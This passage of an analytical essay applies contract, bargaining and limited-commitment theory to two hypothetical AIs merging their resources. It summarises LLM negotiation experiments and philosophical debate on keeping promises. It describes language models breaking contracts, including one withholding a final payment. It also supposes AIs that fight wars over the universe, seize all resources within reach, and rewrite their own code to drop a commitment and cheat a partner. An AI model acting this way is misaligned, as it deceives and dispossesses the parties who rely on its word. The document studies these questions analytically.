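| Parties who can accept or refuse | None remain | The surviving parts, if the merged agent can't easily replace them |
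| An enforceable default | No separate default; the merged agent follows its goal | Whatever a deadlock would bring, which the builders can partly choose |
| An enforcer outside the bargain | None, unless A and B leave one behind | The central planner at best, and it has a goal of its own |

Most of the theory does not apply after a full fusion, but it still offers advice for A and B while they are drafting. They should put any term they would later be tempted to drop into the merged agent's goal, because the agent will treat a promise outside its goal as a hindrance. The drawback is that neither party will be able to correct a mistake in the draft.

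More of the theory applies to a partial fusion, but enforcement is a problem. The court in the seller example doesn't care whether the price is £40 or £60, whereas the central planner of a merged agent does care how the resources are used. Suppose A and B agreed that a part caught diverting output must leave its factories idle for a month. Idle factories would lower the weighted sum, so the planner would gain by waiving the punishment. It would be more willing to enforce a penalty that moved output from one goal to the other without wasting any, although it would resist even that if the penalty moved the division away from the one its weights favour.

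A court could in principle stand outside the whole arrangement. That might work for two AI agents that trade on behalf of companies, because a court can seize the companies' assets. But the AIs in Scott Alexander's story together own everything in reach, so no court would be outside their arrangement.

### Leaving a third party behind

If a merger removes the parties who could defend the original terms, perhaps an outsider could defend them instead. A and B could promise to pay the outsider a large sum if anyone reopens the deal.

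Dewatripont and Maskin explain why a penalty owed to a third party usually fails to prevent renegotiation. Suppose two surviving parts would each gain 5 units of resources by dropping a wasteful clause, but would then owe a trustee 30. The trustee gets nothing if they keep the clause, so they can offer the trustee 4 to give up its claim, and all three gain. The penalty works only if the trustee can't be bribed, so Dewatripont and Maskin suggest there might be a market for third parties with a reputation for integrity.

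A trustee that doesn't care about either A's or B's goal can be bribed. One that cares about A's goal enough to refuse a bribe is, in effect, a surviving representative of A, so the merger becomes a partial fusion, and the trustee might then demand more than 76%. A trustee that wanted only to see the agreed terms kept would avoid both problems. AIs may be better placed than people to build one, but they would have to trust it with enough power to stop the merged agent.

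Contracts can also be aimed at outsiders. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, considers a firm that tries to deter a competitor by promising its workers such high severance pay that it would rather keep producing than lay them off. The competitor should expect high output and stay away. But if it enters anyway, the firm and its workers will both want to cancel the severance pay and cut production. If they know everything about each other, they can do so at once, so the contract doesn't deter the competitor. If one side has private information, renegotiation takes longer and production stays too high for a while, which may be enough to keep the competitor out.

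A and B might want a similar commitment against a third AI, C. They could agree that if C attacks, the merged agent will keep fighting until it has lost its last factory. In a partial fusion, A's and B's parts would both want to cancel that promise after an attack. They would probably know more about each other than a firm and its workers do, so they could cancel it sooner. In a full fusion, A and B could make retaliation part of the merged agent's goal, where no later agreement could remove it. If C attacked anyway, the merged agent would then have to fight a ruinous war that neither A nor B would have wanted.

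### Contracts that people come to feel entitled to

In all these models, the old contract matters only through what it makes enforceable. Experiments with people suggest that such a contract also changes what the parties think they deserve.

The economists Ernst Fehr, Oliver Hart and Christian Zehnder tested this in an experiment published in 2011. Buyers and sellers signed contracts before they knew the seller's costs. Each contract either fixed the price or set a range from which the buyer would later choose it. Sellers could then deliver either normal or low quality. Low quality hurt the buyer and cost the seller slightly more, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it.

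Sellers delivered low quality much more often when the contract had set a price range. They seem to have compared the final price with what they might have got, and punished buyers who chose from the low end. A fixed price gave them less to be disappointed about. Many buyers chose fixed prices, even though these ruled out trade when costs turned out to be high. In later experiments, the same economists let the parties make informal agreements and renegotiate, and the basic pattern held.

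If the two surviving parts reacted as these sellers did, a record of the 76:24 deal would still matter after the fight that justified it had become impossible. A's part would treat any share below 76% as a loss and might work less well if it had to accept one. Whether AI agents would react this way is a separate question.

### Language models that write their own contracts

Researchers have begun letting language-model agents negotiate contracts and then act under them. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two copies of the same model play a board game called CT-Bench. Each must cross a four-by-four grid of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's chips. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and every chip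 left over earns 5.

In the main version of the game, players can promise to pay for each other's moves, but nothing binds them. Across six models, players broke 32 percent of these promises on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1 percent and Qwen-3-30B broke 94 percent. Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move, in one of three forms:

- A program lists the squares that each player will pay for and transfers the chips automatically. A player who can't pay scores zero.
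- The contract stays in ordinary language, and another model reads the whole negotiation before each move to decide whether the contract covers it.
- A program transfers points from one player to the other when somebody reaches the goal.

On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 61 percent of the time without a contract, 79 percent with the programmed list of squares, and 46 percent with the contract in ordinary language. Players with the ordinary-language contract proposed fewer additional trades, and when they refused one, they usually said the contract already covered what they needed.

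On some boards, only one player could reach the goal alone, which gave it an outside option. The programmed list raised the weaker player's average score by 68 percent but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. Nearly half of these contracts gave both players the same number of squares. This resembles the outside option principle, under which an option that isn't good enough to use doesn't affect the terms. Wyse and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the models may have failed to spot better deals. When contracts were about points, their terms were often very unequal, and 39 percent promised points to only one player.

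The contracts in CT-Bench worked partly because the players could not break them. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tests contracts that nobody enforces. In its test, ContractSim, a customer and a supplier negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. The models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, were newer and stronger than those in CT-Bench.

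The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, although about 15 percent of the contracts left one side worse off than no deal. To test whether the models would keep a contract, Sajja and colleagues gave them 180 ready-made ones and paired each model with a program that kept its side as long as the model did. The models broke the contract first in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. The rate was highest for GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer, which typically withheld the last payment after receiving all the goods. A partner in a staged merger could likewise withhold the last transfer.

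Making the contracts easier to keep did not reduce breaches. Telling the models not to break a contract first, or that they would meet the same partner again, cut the breach rate to between 3 and 13 percent. The models had otherwise been told only to maximise their utility, so the high rates reflect that instruction rather than a fixed disposition.

A third experiment comes closer to repeated negotiation. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), two agents play four rounds in which they draw on a shared pool of resources for their private projects. Each can send up to five messages before choosing what to take, and if they take too much between them, both get nothing. When their goals conflicted most, they achieved 18 percent of the best possible joint score without messages and 63 percent with them.

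Yao and colleagues also found that old agreements could be hard to change. When two copies of Qwen 3.5 Flash had compatible goals but had settled on a poor division, they repeated it exactly in 31 of 51 cases. When one of them lost its memory between rounds, they repeated it in only 5 of 24. The samples are small, and the cause may be a habit of copying earlier text rather than something like the sellers' sense of entitlement. Either way, the earlier deal influenced the next one even though it wasn't enforceable.

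| Experiment | Who enforces the terms | Could the agents renegotiate? |
|---|---|---|
| Wyse and colleagues | A program, or a model acting as judge | No |
| Sajja and colleagues | Nobody | No, and they could not communicate after signing |
| Yao and colleagues | Nobody | They negotiated afresh each round, with no earlier contract in force |

None of the three tested renegotiation of a binding contract, and both contract studies list it as future work. A small change to CT-Bench would bring it closer to the merger problem. Two players could sign a contract on a board where one of them can reach the goal alone. The experimenters could then block that player's route and let the two renegotiate, with the original contract as the default in some games and no contract as the default in others. If the models bargain as the theory predicts, the player whose route was blocked should keep its terms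 when the original contract is the default and lose its advantage when there is no contract to fall back on.

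## What happens to the weights if a party can still leave?

Many long agreements last even though no court enforces them, because each party would lose more than it gained by leaving. Economists call this limited commitment. It fits two AIs that have pooled most of their resources but could still separate, and the theory specifies what happens to the compromise weights when leaving becomes more attractive to one of them.

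The theory rests on the participation constraint, which requires that each party get at least as much by staying in an agreement as by leaving it. If the constraint fails for any party at any time, the agreement will break up.

### A rule for moving the weights

Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, studied a firm and a worker who agree on a wage for many years. Either can break the contract without penalty and hire or work at the going market wage, which rises and falls at random. In the best contract that neither would ever break, the wage is steadier than the market wage. Around each market wage there is a range of contract wages that both sides would accept. If last year's contract wage is inside this year's range, it stays the same. Otherwise it changes by the smallest amount that brings it into the range.

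Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, extended the rule to two households that help each other through bad years. In their model, a household keeps to the agreement as long as

gain this year + expected discounted gain in later years ≥ −(penalty for leaving)

The gains are relative to what the household would have if it lived on its own income. The first term is negative in a year when the household has to help the other one. The penalty stands for anything else a household would suffer for breaking its word, such as a reprimand from the village council.

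The rule applies to compromise weights because of how an efficient agreement divides things. It gives each party resources until one more unit would add the same amount to the weighted sum whichever party received it. Anyone who can see the division and knows the utility functions can therefore work out the weights. For each set of circumstances, there is a range of weights at which neither party would rather leave, and the best agreement follows two steps:

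1. If the current weights are inside today's range, keep them.
2. If one party would rather leave, raise its weight until it is just willing to stay.

Once the weights have changed, the agreement has no further step that moves them back. The parties have diminishing returns, so they lose more from a bad year than they gain from an equally good one. The best agreement therefore changes the division as seldom and as little as it can.

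### Five years of A and B

Suppose A and B have pooled their resources on agreed terms of 76:24, which give them utilities of 0.873 and 0.488, but either can still leave. The value of leaving changes from year to year. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each change is a surprise and that both parties expect it to last. Each party then only has to compare its current utility with what it would get by leaving.

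| Year | Leaving is worth (to A, to B) | Who would leave on last year's terms? | A's share | A's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0) | Nobody | 76% | 0.64 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.6) | B | 64% | 0.57 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.2) | Nobody | 64% | 0.57 |
| 4 | (0.85, 0.2) | A | 72% | 0.62 |
| 5 | (0, 0) | Nobody | 72% | 0.62 |

In year 2, B finds a way to run 36% of the resources alone, which would be worth 0.6 to it. A raises B's share to exactly 36%. B keeps this larger share in year 3, even though its opportunity has mostly gone. In year 4, A's own prospects improve, and it wins back part of the share it gave up.

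By year 5, leaving is worth nothing to either party, so the participation constraint can no longer bind and the weights stay at 72:28 permanently. If both exits had closed right after year 1, the weights would have stayed at the original 76:24. On this theory, the weights outlast the alternatives that produced them. A's chances in a fight helped set its share, and B cannot reduce that share just because those chances have disappeared.

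A new Nash bargain from a disagreement point of (0, 0) would give 50:50, but only if work stops while the parties negotiate, as in the deadlocks discussed earlier. Under limited commitment, B can only stay or leave, so it stays if it has no alternative to the merger.

The table also shows that an agreement can stop depending on its original terms. B's share in year 2 would have been 36% even if the original deal had been 90:10, because the new share depends only on what B could get by leaving. Ligon and colleagues prove in general that once one of two parties has had to be persuaded to stay, the future of the agreement depends on the circumstances at that moment and not on anything earlier. A record of the original bargain would then not help the parties work out what their terms should be.

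### When the parties see the changes coming

Parties that know their fortunes will vary can do better, because each will need the other some day. In an example from Ligon and colleagues, two households have the same normal income, and each has a 10% chance of losing half of it in any year. Say the normal income is 100. If only one household has a loss, the two have 150 between them, and the other must hand over 25 to divide it equally.

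With logarithmic utility, the lucky household is always willing to do this if the discount factor from one year to the next is above about 0.965. Below about 0.855, neither household will ever help the other. In between, they share some of the risk. At a discount factor of 0.95, the lucky household in the example would rather leave than hand over 25, but it will hand over 23.5 and keep 76.5, or 51% of the total.

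Under the updating rule, the household that gave help keeps its 51% share in the following years. When both households have normal incomes, it gets 102 and the other gets 98. The shares switch to 49% and 51% in the first year when it alone has a loss. Ligon and colleagues compare the pattern to a loan, since the household that received help pays a little back each year. The loan is unusual because the next one-sided loss cancels whatever is still owed.

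Whether the weights keep moving therefore depends on how patient the parties are. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing Without Commitment*, found that people eventually share risk fully if they are patient enough and never do otherwise. Ligon and colleagues show that the weights eventually settle, wherever they started, if any agreement with permanently fixed weights can survive. If the starting weights were acceptable to both sides in all circumstances, they never move. A large enough penalty for leaving has the same effect, however impatient the parties are.

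Whether the weights stay fixed depends on how much the parties care about the time when their fortunes might be reversed. Software agents can deal with each other so often that hardly any value is lost between one round and the next, but that alone doesn't keep the weights fixed. The households' good years are brief, whereas B might find a better way to live alone and expect it to work for a century. Frequent dealings with A would then give B no extra reason to stay.

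The threat that holds these agreements together may also not be credible. If a household breaks its word, the two are supposed to live apart forever, although both would gain by making up. Ligon and colleagues propose a remedy similar to the penance in the prisoner's dilemma. The households can replace the break-up with an efficient agreement that leaves the cheater no better off than if it lived alone. The other household then gets the most it could ever get, so it has no reason to forgive. If the break-up was the only penalty, the agreement with this change passes Farrell and Maskin's weak test.

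With more than two parties, the others have to give up some of their shares to keep one that wants to leave. In the version that Ligon and colleagues solve for a whole village, each household that is content to stay gives up the same proportion of its share. If a third AI, C, had to be persuaded to stay in a merger with A and B, C's weight would rise, but the ratio of A's weight to B's would not change.

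That result assumes that parties leave one at a time. Bold, in *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing*, calls this inconsistent because the models let a whole group coordinate on an agreement but do not let part of the group coordinate on leaving it. When Bold allows groups to leave together, the terms for a member who must be persuaded to stay depend on past events and on the current incomes of other such members. A and B could then pressure C by threatening to leave together, even if neither could manage alone, and the history of the agreement would matter again.

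### Evidence from three villages

Ligon and colleagues tested their model on Aurepalle, Shirapur and Kanzara, three farming villages in southern India, using six years of survey data on the income and consumption of about 35 households in each. The economist Robert Townsend had already found that these villagers shared much of their risk but not all of it. When a household's income fell, its consumption fell somewhat too, which would not happen if the village kept fixed weights.

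The test compared four models. In one, every household lives on its own income. In another, the village shares everything with fixed weights. The other two allow households to leave, but differ in what happens to the weights after they have been changed to persuade a household to stay. In one of these, the weights return to their original values as soon as that would not cause any household to leave. In the other, they stay where they are, as in the updating rule. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and actual consumption, where 1 is perfect.

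| Village | Everyone lives alone | Fixed weights | Weights return | Weights stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurepalle | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Shirapur | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Kanzara | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The two models with exit fit best in every village, which is good evidence that the freedom to leave affects how people share. The evidence that the weights stay put is weaker. The last model fit only slightly better than the one before it, and it had an extra adjustable number, the discount factor, to help. The villagers might have felt some pull back towards their original terms that these data would barely show.

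The model also had trouble matching both inequality and how consumption responds to income. When Ligon and colleagues tuned it to match changes in each household's share of consumption, it predicted that this share would change by about an eighth as much as the household's share of village income. The real figures were 12% in Shirapur and 13% in Kanzara, which is very close, but 28% in Aurepalle. This version also predicted far more inequality than the villages had and overestimated how much wealthy households consumed. The version tuned to match levels of consumption came closer on inequality but predicted that consumption would barely respond to changes in income.

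One possible reading is that the better-off households could have demanded more in return for staying, but did not. Ligon and colleagues suggest other explanations: wealthy households may feel differently about risk, they tend to be larger, and the model ignores savings. The first reading matters for mergers because an AI that maximises a utility function would presumably not show such restraint, so the model might describe such an AI better than it described the villagers.

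Further evidence comes from a later paper on labour contracts, in which Thomas and Worrall report considerable empirical support for models where only one side is free to leave. An absorption is similar because only the surviving party can break the agreement.

An outsider who sees a merged agent's weights drifting can't assume that the freedom to leave is the cause, because parties that hide information from each other also share risk badly. Kocherlakota shows that an observer can tell the two causes apart by how past events affect the present terms.

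### Agreements that nobody wants to dissolve

The villages had survived as communities, so they are not evidence of whether a group of AIs would form a lasting merger. Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, splits that question into arrival (whether an agreement that includes everybody ever forms) and persistence (whether it lasts once formed).

In Jobst Heitzig's model, players can sign binding agreements, and groups that have already signed one can join a larger one, so agreements nest. His main example is countries that link their carbon markets. Everyone covered by a new agreement has to approve it, and its members then divide whatever it adds to their joint payoff compared with just before they signed. If someone ends an agreement, every larger agreement built on it ends too, because one of the groups that signed it no longer exists. The total payoff is highest when one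 agreement covers everyone.

Heitzig considers two rules for ending an agreement. Unanimous termination requires consent from everyone in the outermost agreement affected, while unilateral termination lets any member of an agreement end it. He proves that under either rule, players never dissolve an all-inclusive agreement once they reach it, however patient they are.

The parties would never unanimously choose to dissolve the agreement. Each would have to expect to gain from dissolving it, so their total payoff would have to rise, but it is already as high as it can be.

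Under unilateral termination, one unhappy member is enough, so the proof has to look at how the agreement came about. Suppose that A and B had a deal and then signed a larger one with C. A now has two ways out:

- It can end the three-way agreement. This takes everybody back to where they were just before signing. A approved the three-way agreement because it preferred it to that situation, and nothing has changed since.
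- It can end its older deal with B, which brings down the three-way agreement as well. But A could have ended the deal with B before C joined, with the same result. If A preferred that, it would have done it instead of signing.

The condition that "nothing has changed since" matters a lot here. In Heitzig's model, the payoffs attached to each set of agreements are fixed forever, so an exit that was unattractive on the day of signing stays unattractive. In the table of A and B's five years, B would have left in year 2 if A had not given it more, because B had found an opportunity that did not exist when it signed. Heitzig acknowledges that his model leaves out private information, mistakes and changes in the environment. In the village model, fortunes change, and the agreement lasts only because the parties adjust its terms.

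It is harder to prove that players will reach an all-inclusive agreement than that they will keep one. Heitzig proves that three players will reach one. For larger groups, he proves it if the players are impatient enough, or if every player prefers every possible all-inclusive agreement to every smaller arrangement. Otherwise, the players can fail only if smaller agreements form and dissolve forever. Heitzig rules out cycles that follow a fixed schedule, but a cycle with random steps remains possible. He has rechecked the proofs that players will keep an all-inclusive agreement since changing some of the model's definitions in the latest version, but he still treats some of the other results as provisional.

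### The coalition lasts, but do its terms?

In Heitzig's model, the order in which players sign affects what each of them gets. One of his examples has three identical players, who could be three AIs:

- With no agreements, each gets 2.5.
- If A and B sign a deal, they get 3 each. C gets 4.5, because it benefits from their efforts without contributing as much.
- If all three sign at once, the total rises from 7.5 to 13.5, and they share the gain equally. Each gets 4.5.
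- If A and B sign first and C joins later, the second agreement raises the total from 10.5 to 13.5. Each gets a third of that gain, so A and B end up with 4 each and C with 5.5.

Once C has joined, the older deal between A and B affects only how the shares are divided, not what anyone does. It serves as a record of where the second negotiation began. If A and B could delete that record and have the shares recalculated, each would gain 0.5 and C would lose 1.

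Heitzig allows A and B to end their deal only if they also end the three-way agreement. He explains that deleting the old deal alone would let two members rewrite the terms of an agreement that still binds C, which he considers renegotiation rather than termination.

The persistence theorem therefore shows that the coalition lasts, but not whether its terms would survive if someone could reopen them. In the model, members fix the division when they sign and cannot change it afterwards. Heitzig calls this the assumption he would least like to defend, and the first he would relax, among those that let him treat a coalition as a single player. He suspects that letting members renegotiate would substantially change his results about arrival.

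The village model, by contrast, lets the terms change within a standing agreement, but only when a member has a credible reason to leave. Neither model covers a member that stays in the coalition but works badly until it gets a larger share. Heitzig notes a related gap in that a member that cannot leave an agreement may still fail to honour it.

### Faster negotiators and the case left open

Heitzig also considers negotiation by software agents. His discount factor combines impatience, the risk that the whole process breaks down, and the time between chances to change the agreements. Software agents might negotiate in seconds instead of years, which would push the discount factor towards 1.

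This makes it harder to prove that the players will reach the all-inclusive agreement. When rounds are short, players lose almost nothing if a round ends without that agreement, so each can hold out for a better division. Heitzig argues that unilateral termination is also the natural default for software, because an agent can always stop carrying out its side. He cannot say whether the all-inclusive agreement must form when termination is unilateral, the discount factor is close to 1, and members divide only the immediate gain from each agreement. He points out that faster negotiators would approach this case.

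He advises designers to make agents divide the long-term gain from an agreement instead of the immediate one, because joining then tends to look better to everybody. He also advises them to require unanimous consent to dissolve an agreement, if they can. That is hard to arrange between countries, but software agents could put collateral in escrow, post bonds that they lose by leaving, or let a shared program carry out the agreement.

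He also warns that an agreement that is hard to leave can become a trap in practice, though not in his model, and that a coalition that is efficient for its members may be a cartel to everyone else.

### Keeping an exit or closing it

An exit protects a party if the merged agent turns out to be flawed or dishonest, but it also lets that party demand better terms. A and B have to weigh the protection against the risk of such demands, and the participation constraint helps them decide how much protection to keep.

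Each party could keep a copy of its original program, to be restarted if the merger goes wrong. A copy with no resources is worth little, but if B's copy could also reclaim 20% of the pooled resources, leaving would be worth 0.447 to B. That is slightly less than the 0.488 B gets from the deal, so by the outside option principle, B could not use the exit to demand more. But if the merged agent stopped serving B's goal, B could leave, and its share would fall from 24% to 20% instead of to nothing.

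An exit slightly worse than the deal therefore seems to protect a party without giving it leverage, but it might not stay slightly worse. If a new invention made B's 20% as productive as 36% is now, leaving would be worth 0.6, and B's share would have to rise to 36% to keep B from leaving. An exit that could open by accident would also be more dangerous, because it would act as a disagreement point instead of an outside option.

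The copy protects a party only if something is running that will detect that the merger has gone wrong and restart the copy. If that something represents B, the merger is only partial.

Making it easier to leave can also reduce how much the parties help each other. Ligon and colleagues describe work by Attanasio and Ríos-Rull on compulsory public insurance in communities whose members already help each other informally. The insurance makes it easier to manage alone, so it can weaken that informal help and may leave people worse off.

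If A and B hand over their resources in stages, what they could get by leaving shrinks as the transfer proceeds. Suppose A gives up its weapons first, and for one week B could leave and run 36% of the resources. If the terms are still open to change, B can demand 36% that week, and under the updating rule it would keep that share permanently, even after completing its own transfer.

A and B can avoid this by scheduling their transfers carefully. Each party's utility depends only on the share of resources serving its goal, so the 76:24 terms are safe if A can never leave with more than 76% of the resources and B can never leave with more than 24%. The parties don't have to transfer at the same speed, but the schedule must account for what each could seize or defend while leaving, as well as what it still owns.

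**Escrow.** *Dynamic Risk Sharing with Prepayment* (Karaivanov, 2026) studies a digital platform that insures a person with an uncertain income. The person pays in when income is high and receives money when it is low, but may be tempted to quit in a good year instead of paying. The platform can ask for a deposit before anybody knows the year's income, and the person loses it by quitting. In a good year, the deposit counts towards the payment due. In a bad year, the person gets it back along with the insurance money.

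In Karaivanov's numerical example, income is 2 or 1 with equal chances, and the discount factor is 0.95. Full insurance would provide a steady 1.5, worth 26.625 in total. Quitting in a good year is worth slightly more, 26.638, so full insurance fails. A deposit of about 0.02 is enough to make it work. Karaivanov proves that a large enough deposit always makes full insurance possible, and that even a small one helps.

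In year 2 of A and B's table, B could have left with 36% of the resources. If B had to forfeit a deposit worth about 12% of all the resources when it left, it would have done no better by leaving than by keeping its original share, and the terms would have stayed at 76:24.

Two of Karaivanov's other assumptions limit what escrow can do for a merger. When the platform can't see the person's income, the deposit doesn't help, because it is the same whether the person later tells the truth or lies. A deposit likewise wouldn't stop part of a merged agent from concealing how productive its factories are. Karaivanov also assumes that the platform always keeps its promises. In a merger, B's main fear may be that the merged agent will break its promises, and letting that agent hold B's deposit would take away B's leverage without protecting B.

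A and B could agree to **unanimous dissolution**, meaning that neither can leave without the other's consent. If something can enforce this rule, it works like a very large penalty for leaving, so the weights never move. It is also the least protective design, because if the merged agent starts to favour A's goal, B will want to dissolve the merger and A's part will refuse.

A and B might try to get the protection without the leverage by allowing a party to leave only after an independent check has found that the merged agent broke the terms. A better opportunity elsewhere would not be grounds for leaving, so B could not have used this exit in year 2. But if B could leave just by alleging a breach, it would have the same leverage as before. And if the checker could not see how the merged agent makes its decisions, B would be unable to leave even when the terms had been broken.

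## What could bind a surviving party to one that is gone?

In an absorption, nobody is left to use an exit, claim a deposit, object to a breach or punish it. Suppose A takes all the resources, promising to spend 24% of them on B's goal, and B then shuts down. If A's own goal hasn't changed, keeping the promise gives A a utility of 0.873 and breaking it gives A 1.

A might keep its word to protect its reputation. If it hopes to absorb a third AI, C, and C can see how much A spends on B's goal, cheating B could lead C to refuse a deal. A no longer has this reason once it controls everything within reach.

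B can work this out beforehand. It would get nothing whether it lost a fight or A broke its promise, so it has no reason to hand over its resources peacefully. A would then have to fight for them and would end up with 0.6 instead of 0.873, so A has its own reason to look for a way to bind itself.

If A replaced its old goal with the weighted sum, the problem would not arise, because A would prefer the 76:24 division to any other. The merger would then be a full fusion running on A's old machines. The problem is hard when A keeps its old goal and promises to act against it.

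### Deals that shift power

Political scientists call this difficulty a commitment problem. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when war is costly and some peaceful settlement would leave both better off. One reason is that each side has private information and an incentive to bluff. The other is that they may not be able to trust each other to uphold the settlement.

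Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other to leave him alone. Repeated dealings helped in the prisoner's dilemma, but they don't help here because a dead man can't retaliate.

A deal can create the same problem by making one side stronger. In 1939, Stalin wanted tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finnish government refused, partly because it feared he would use them to press for more. Fearon suggests that Stalin's inability to credibly promise restraint may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

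*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) works out how large a shift in power has to be to cause a war. The paperclip and thumbtack AIs can illustrate the result. As before, the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the universe, so the thumbtack AI can expect 36% of the universe, on average, from fighting today.

Now suppose both AIs know the paperclip AI's chance of winning a war will soon rise to 80%. It could then expect 72% from a war and would accept no less in a settlement, which leaves at most 28% for the thumbtack AI. The paperclip AI might promise today to take less, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger. If the thumbtack AI cares mainly about the long run, it fights now.

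Powell's general condition is that war follows if what one side could get by fighting shifts by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. Here the shift is 18% of the universe (72% instead of 54%) and the saving is 10%. War would not have followed if the paperclip AI's chance of winning had risen by less than about 11 percentage points.

Absorption is an extreme case of this. In Powell's model, the weaker side can still fight after power shifts, even if it is certain to lose, so the stronger side would concede up to a tenth of the universe to avoid the damage. An AI that has shut down can't demand even that much, because it can't fight.

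Handing over resources slowly avoids any sudden shift and may prevent a war between A and B, but it does not protect B's 24%. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over land that is itself a source of military strength. If each small piece of land changes the odds of victory only slightly, the states never fight. The stronger state makes a series of demands, each just small enough for the other to accept. But the state that gives way gets no more from the whole process than it would have got by fighting at the start, and B would have got nothing by fighting.

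One remedy Fearon mentions is for the rising side to give away some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains for this reason. A could likewise leave B enough to defend itself, but B would then have to survive, so the merger would no longer be an absorption.

The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to governments. It argues that commitment problems add to the risk of pre-emptive war as one state gets close to building superintelligence.

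### The hitchhiker's debt

A might still have a reason to keep its promise even if nobody can force it to. Philosophers and AI researchers discuss this question using Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, by Academian and Heighn, gives a common version. You are dying of thirst in the desert when a driver pulls up. You are both completely selfish, and the driver is extremely good at reading faces. The driver will take you to town only if you will pay, say, $1,000 once you arrive. But once you are in town, paying would only cost you money, so you wouldn't pay. The driver sees this in your face and leaves you to die.

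A is the hitchhiker and B is the driver. The difference is that the driver is still around afterwards to complain.

The philosopher David Gauthier argued that a rational person would keep their side of the agreement, a view he called constrained maximisation. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements that benefit everyone who made them, provided the others can be expected to do the same, and otherwise does whatever is best for itself.

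In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) defends the view with a story about two farmers, you and me. My crops will be ready next week and yours in two weeks, and we would both do better by harvesting together. But I am about to sell my farm and retire to Florida, where I will never meet you or our neighbours again. Once you have helped me, helping you would be work with no benefit to me. You know this, so you don't help, and we each harvest alone.

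Gauthier thinks I have made a mistake about my reasons. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. You will help me only if I sincerely assure you that I will help you in return.
2. I can't give a sincere assurance if I expect to have good reason to break it.
3. I therefore can't choose, as a single plan, to give a sincere assurance and then break it. The best plan I can choose is to give the assurance and keep it.
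4. We should judge a way of making decisions by how well it makes our lives go, including the opportunities it opens up. A way of deciding that lets me give assurances does better than one that doesn't.

It follows that keeping my word is rational, even though breaking it would be better for me when the time comes.

Gauthier adds the condition that, when I commit myself, I must expect carrying out the commitment to leave me better off than if I had never made it. A's promise meets this condition, because keeping it is worth 0.873 and fighting is worth only 0.6. A's earlier threat to fight does not, because carrying it out would give A 0.6 instead of the 0.7 it could get by separating peacefully. On this test, A has reason to honour the deal but would have had no reason to carry out the threat that improved its terms.

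In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, McClennen (1988) took up Gauthier's argument using his own idea of resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and then carries it out because it adopted it. Most economists instead assume an agent that predicts where it will later be tempted to deviate and rules out any plan it would not follow, so it never gets out of the desert.

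### Does a useful disposition make the act rational?

Parfit rejects Gauthier's argument in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit, 2001). He accepts that it can be good for us to be trustworthy, and rational to make ourselves so, but denies that this makes it rational to act in a trustworthy way when doing so is bad for us.

In one of Parfit's examples, you and I are on a desert island and can read each other's intentions. You keep threatening to explode a bomb unless I obey you, so I train myself to ignore threats. This is sensible, because you will stop threatening me if you know it won't work. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. Parfit thinks it was rational for me to become someone who ignores threats, but that it would be absurd to say I should now refuse you the coconut and die.

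Gauthier once accepted that I should refuse to give in to the threat. He later held that we need not stick to a disposition if we know that acquiring it made our lives go worse. Parfit replied by changing the example so that ignoring threats had earlier saved my life. In that case the disposition has done me more good than harm, so on Gauthier's revised view I should still refuse.

Parfit also objects that being trustworthy helps us while we are negotiating an agreement, because nobody would make one with us otherwise, but does not always help us when the time comes to keep it. We would be better off if we could lose the disposition just long enough to break a promise in secret. This applies directly to absorption, where A benefits from being trustworthy until B has shut down. After that, A gives up 24% of the resources forever by staying trustworthy.

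Gauthier's best reply is that Parfit's standard of rationality is self-defeating. If you judge each act only by its consequences from that moment on, you do worse by your own standard than somebody who doesn't. He illustrates this with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich scholar will give you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow morning that will make you ill for a day. You get the money whether or not you then drink it. Gauthier points out that anyone would agree to spend the night strapped to a couch with a timer set to release the toxin, if that were the only way to get the money. Deciding to drink it would achieve the same result without the straps, so he thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin."

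Parfit can accept nearly all of this. On the standard view of self-interest, too, you should, if you can, become someone who would drink the toxin. The two views disagree only about whether drinking it is then rational or irrational but useful.

B needs to know what A will do, and it can leave that question open. Parfit and Gauthier agree that a trustworthy A could get a better deal. But B should worry that A might change. People find it hard to drop a habit of honesty briefly, whereas an AI may be able to rewrite its own code. An A that valued its commitment for its own sake would not want to delete it in order to cheat B, but an A that had adopted it as a useful tool might delete it once it stopped being useful.

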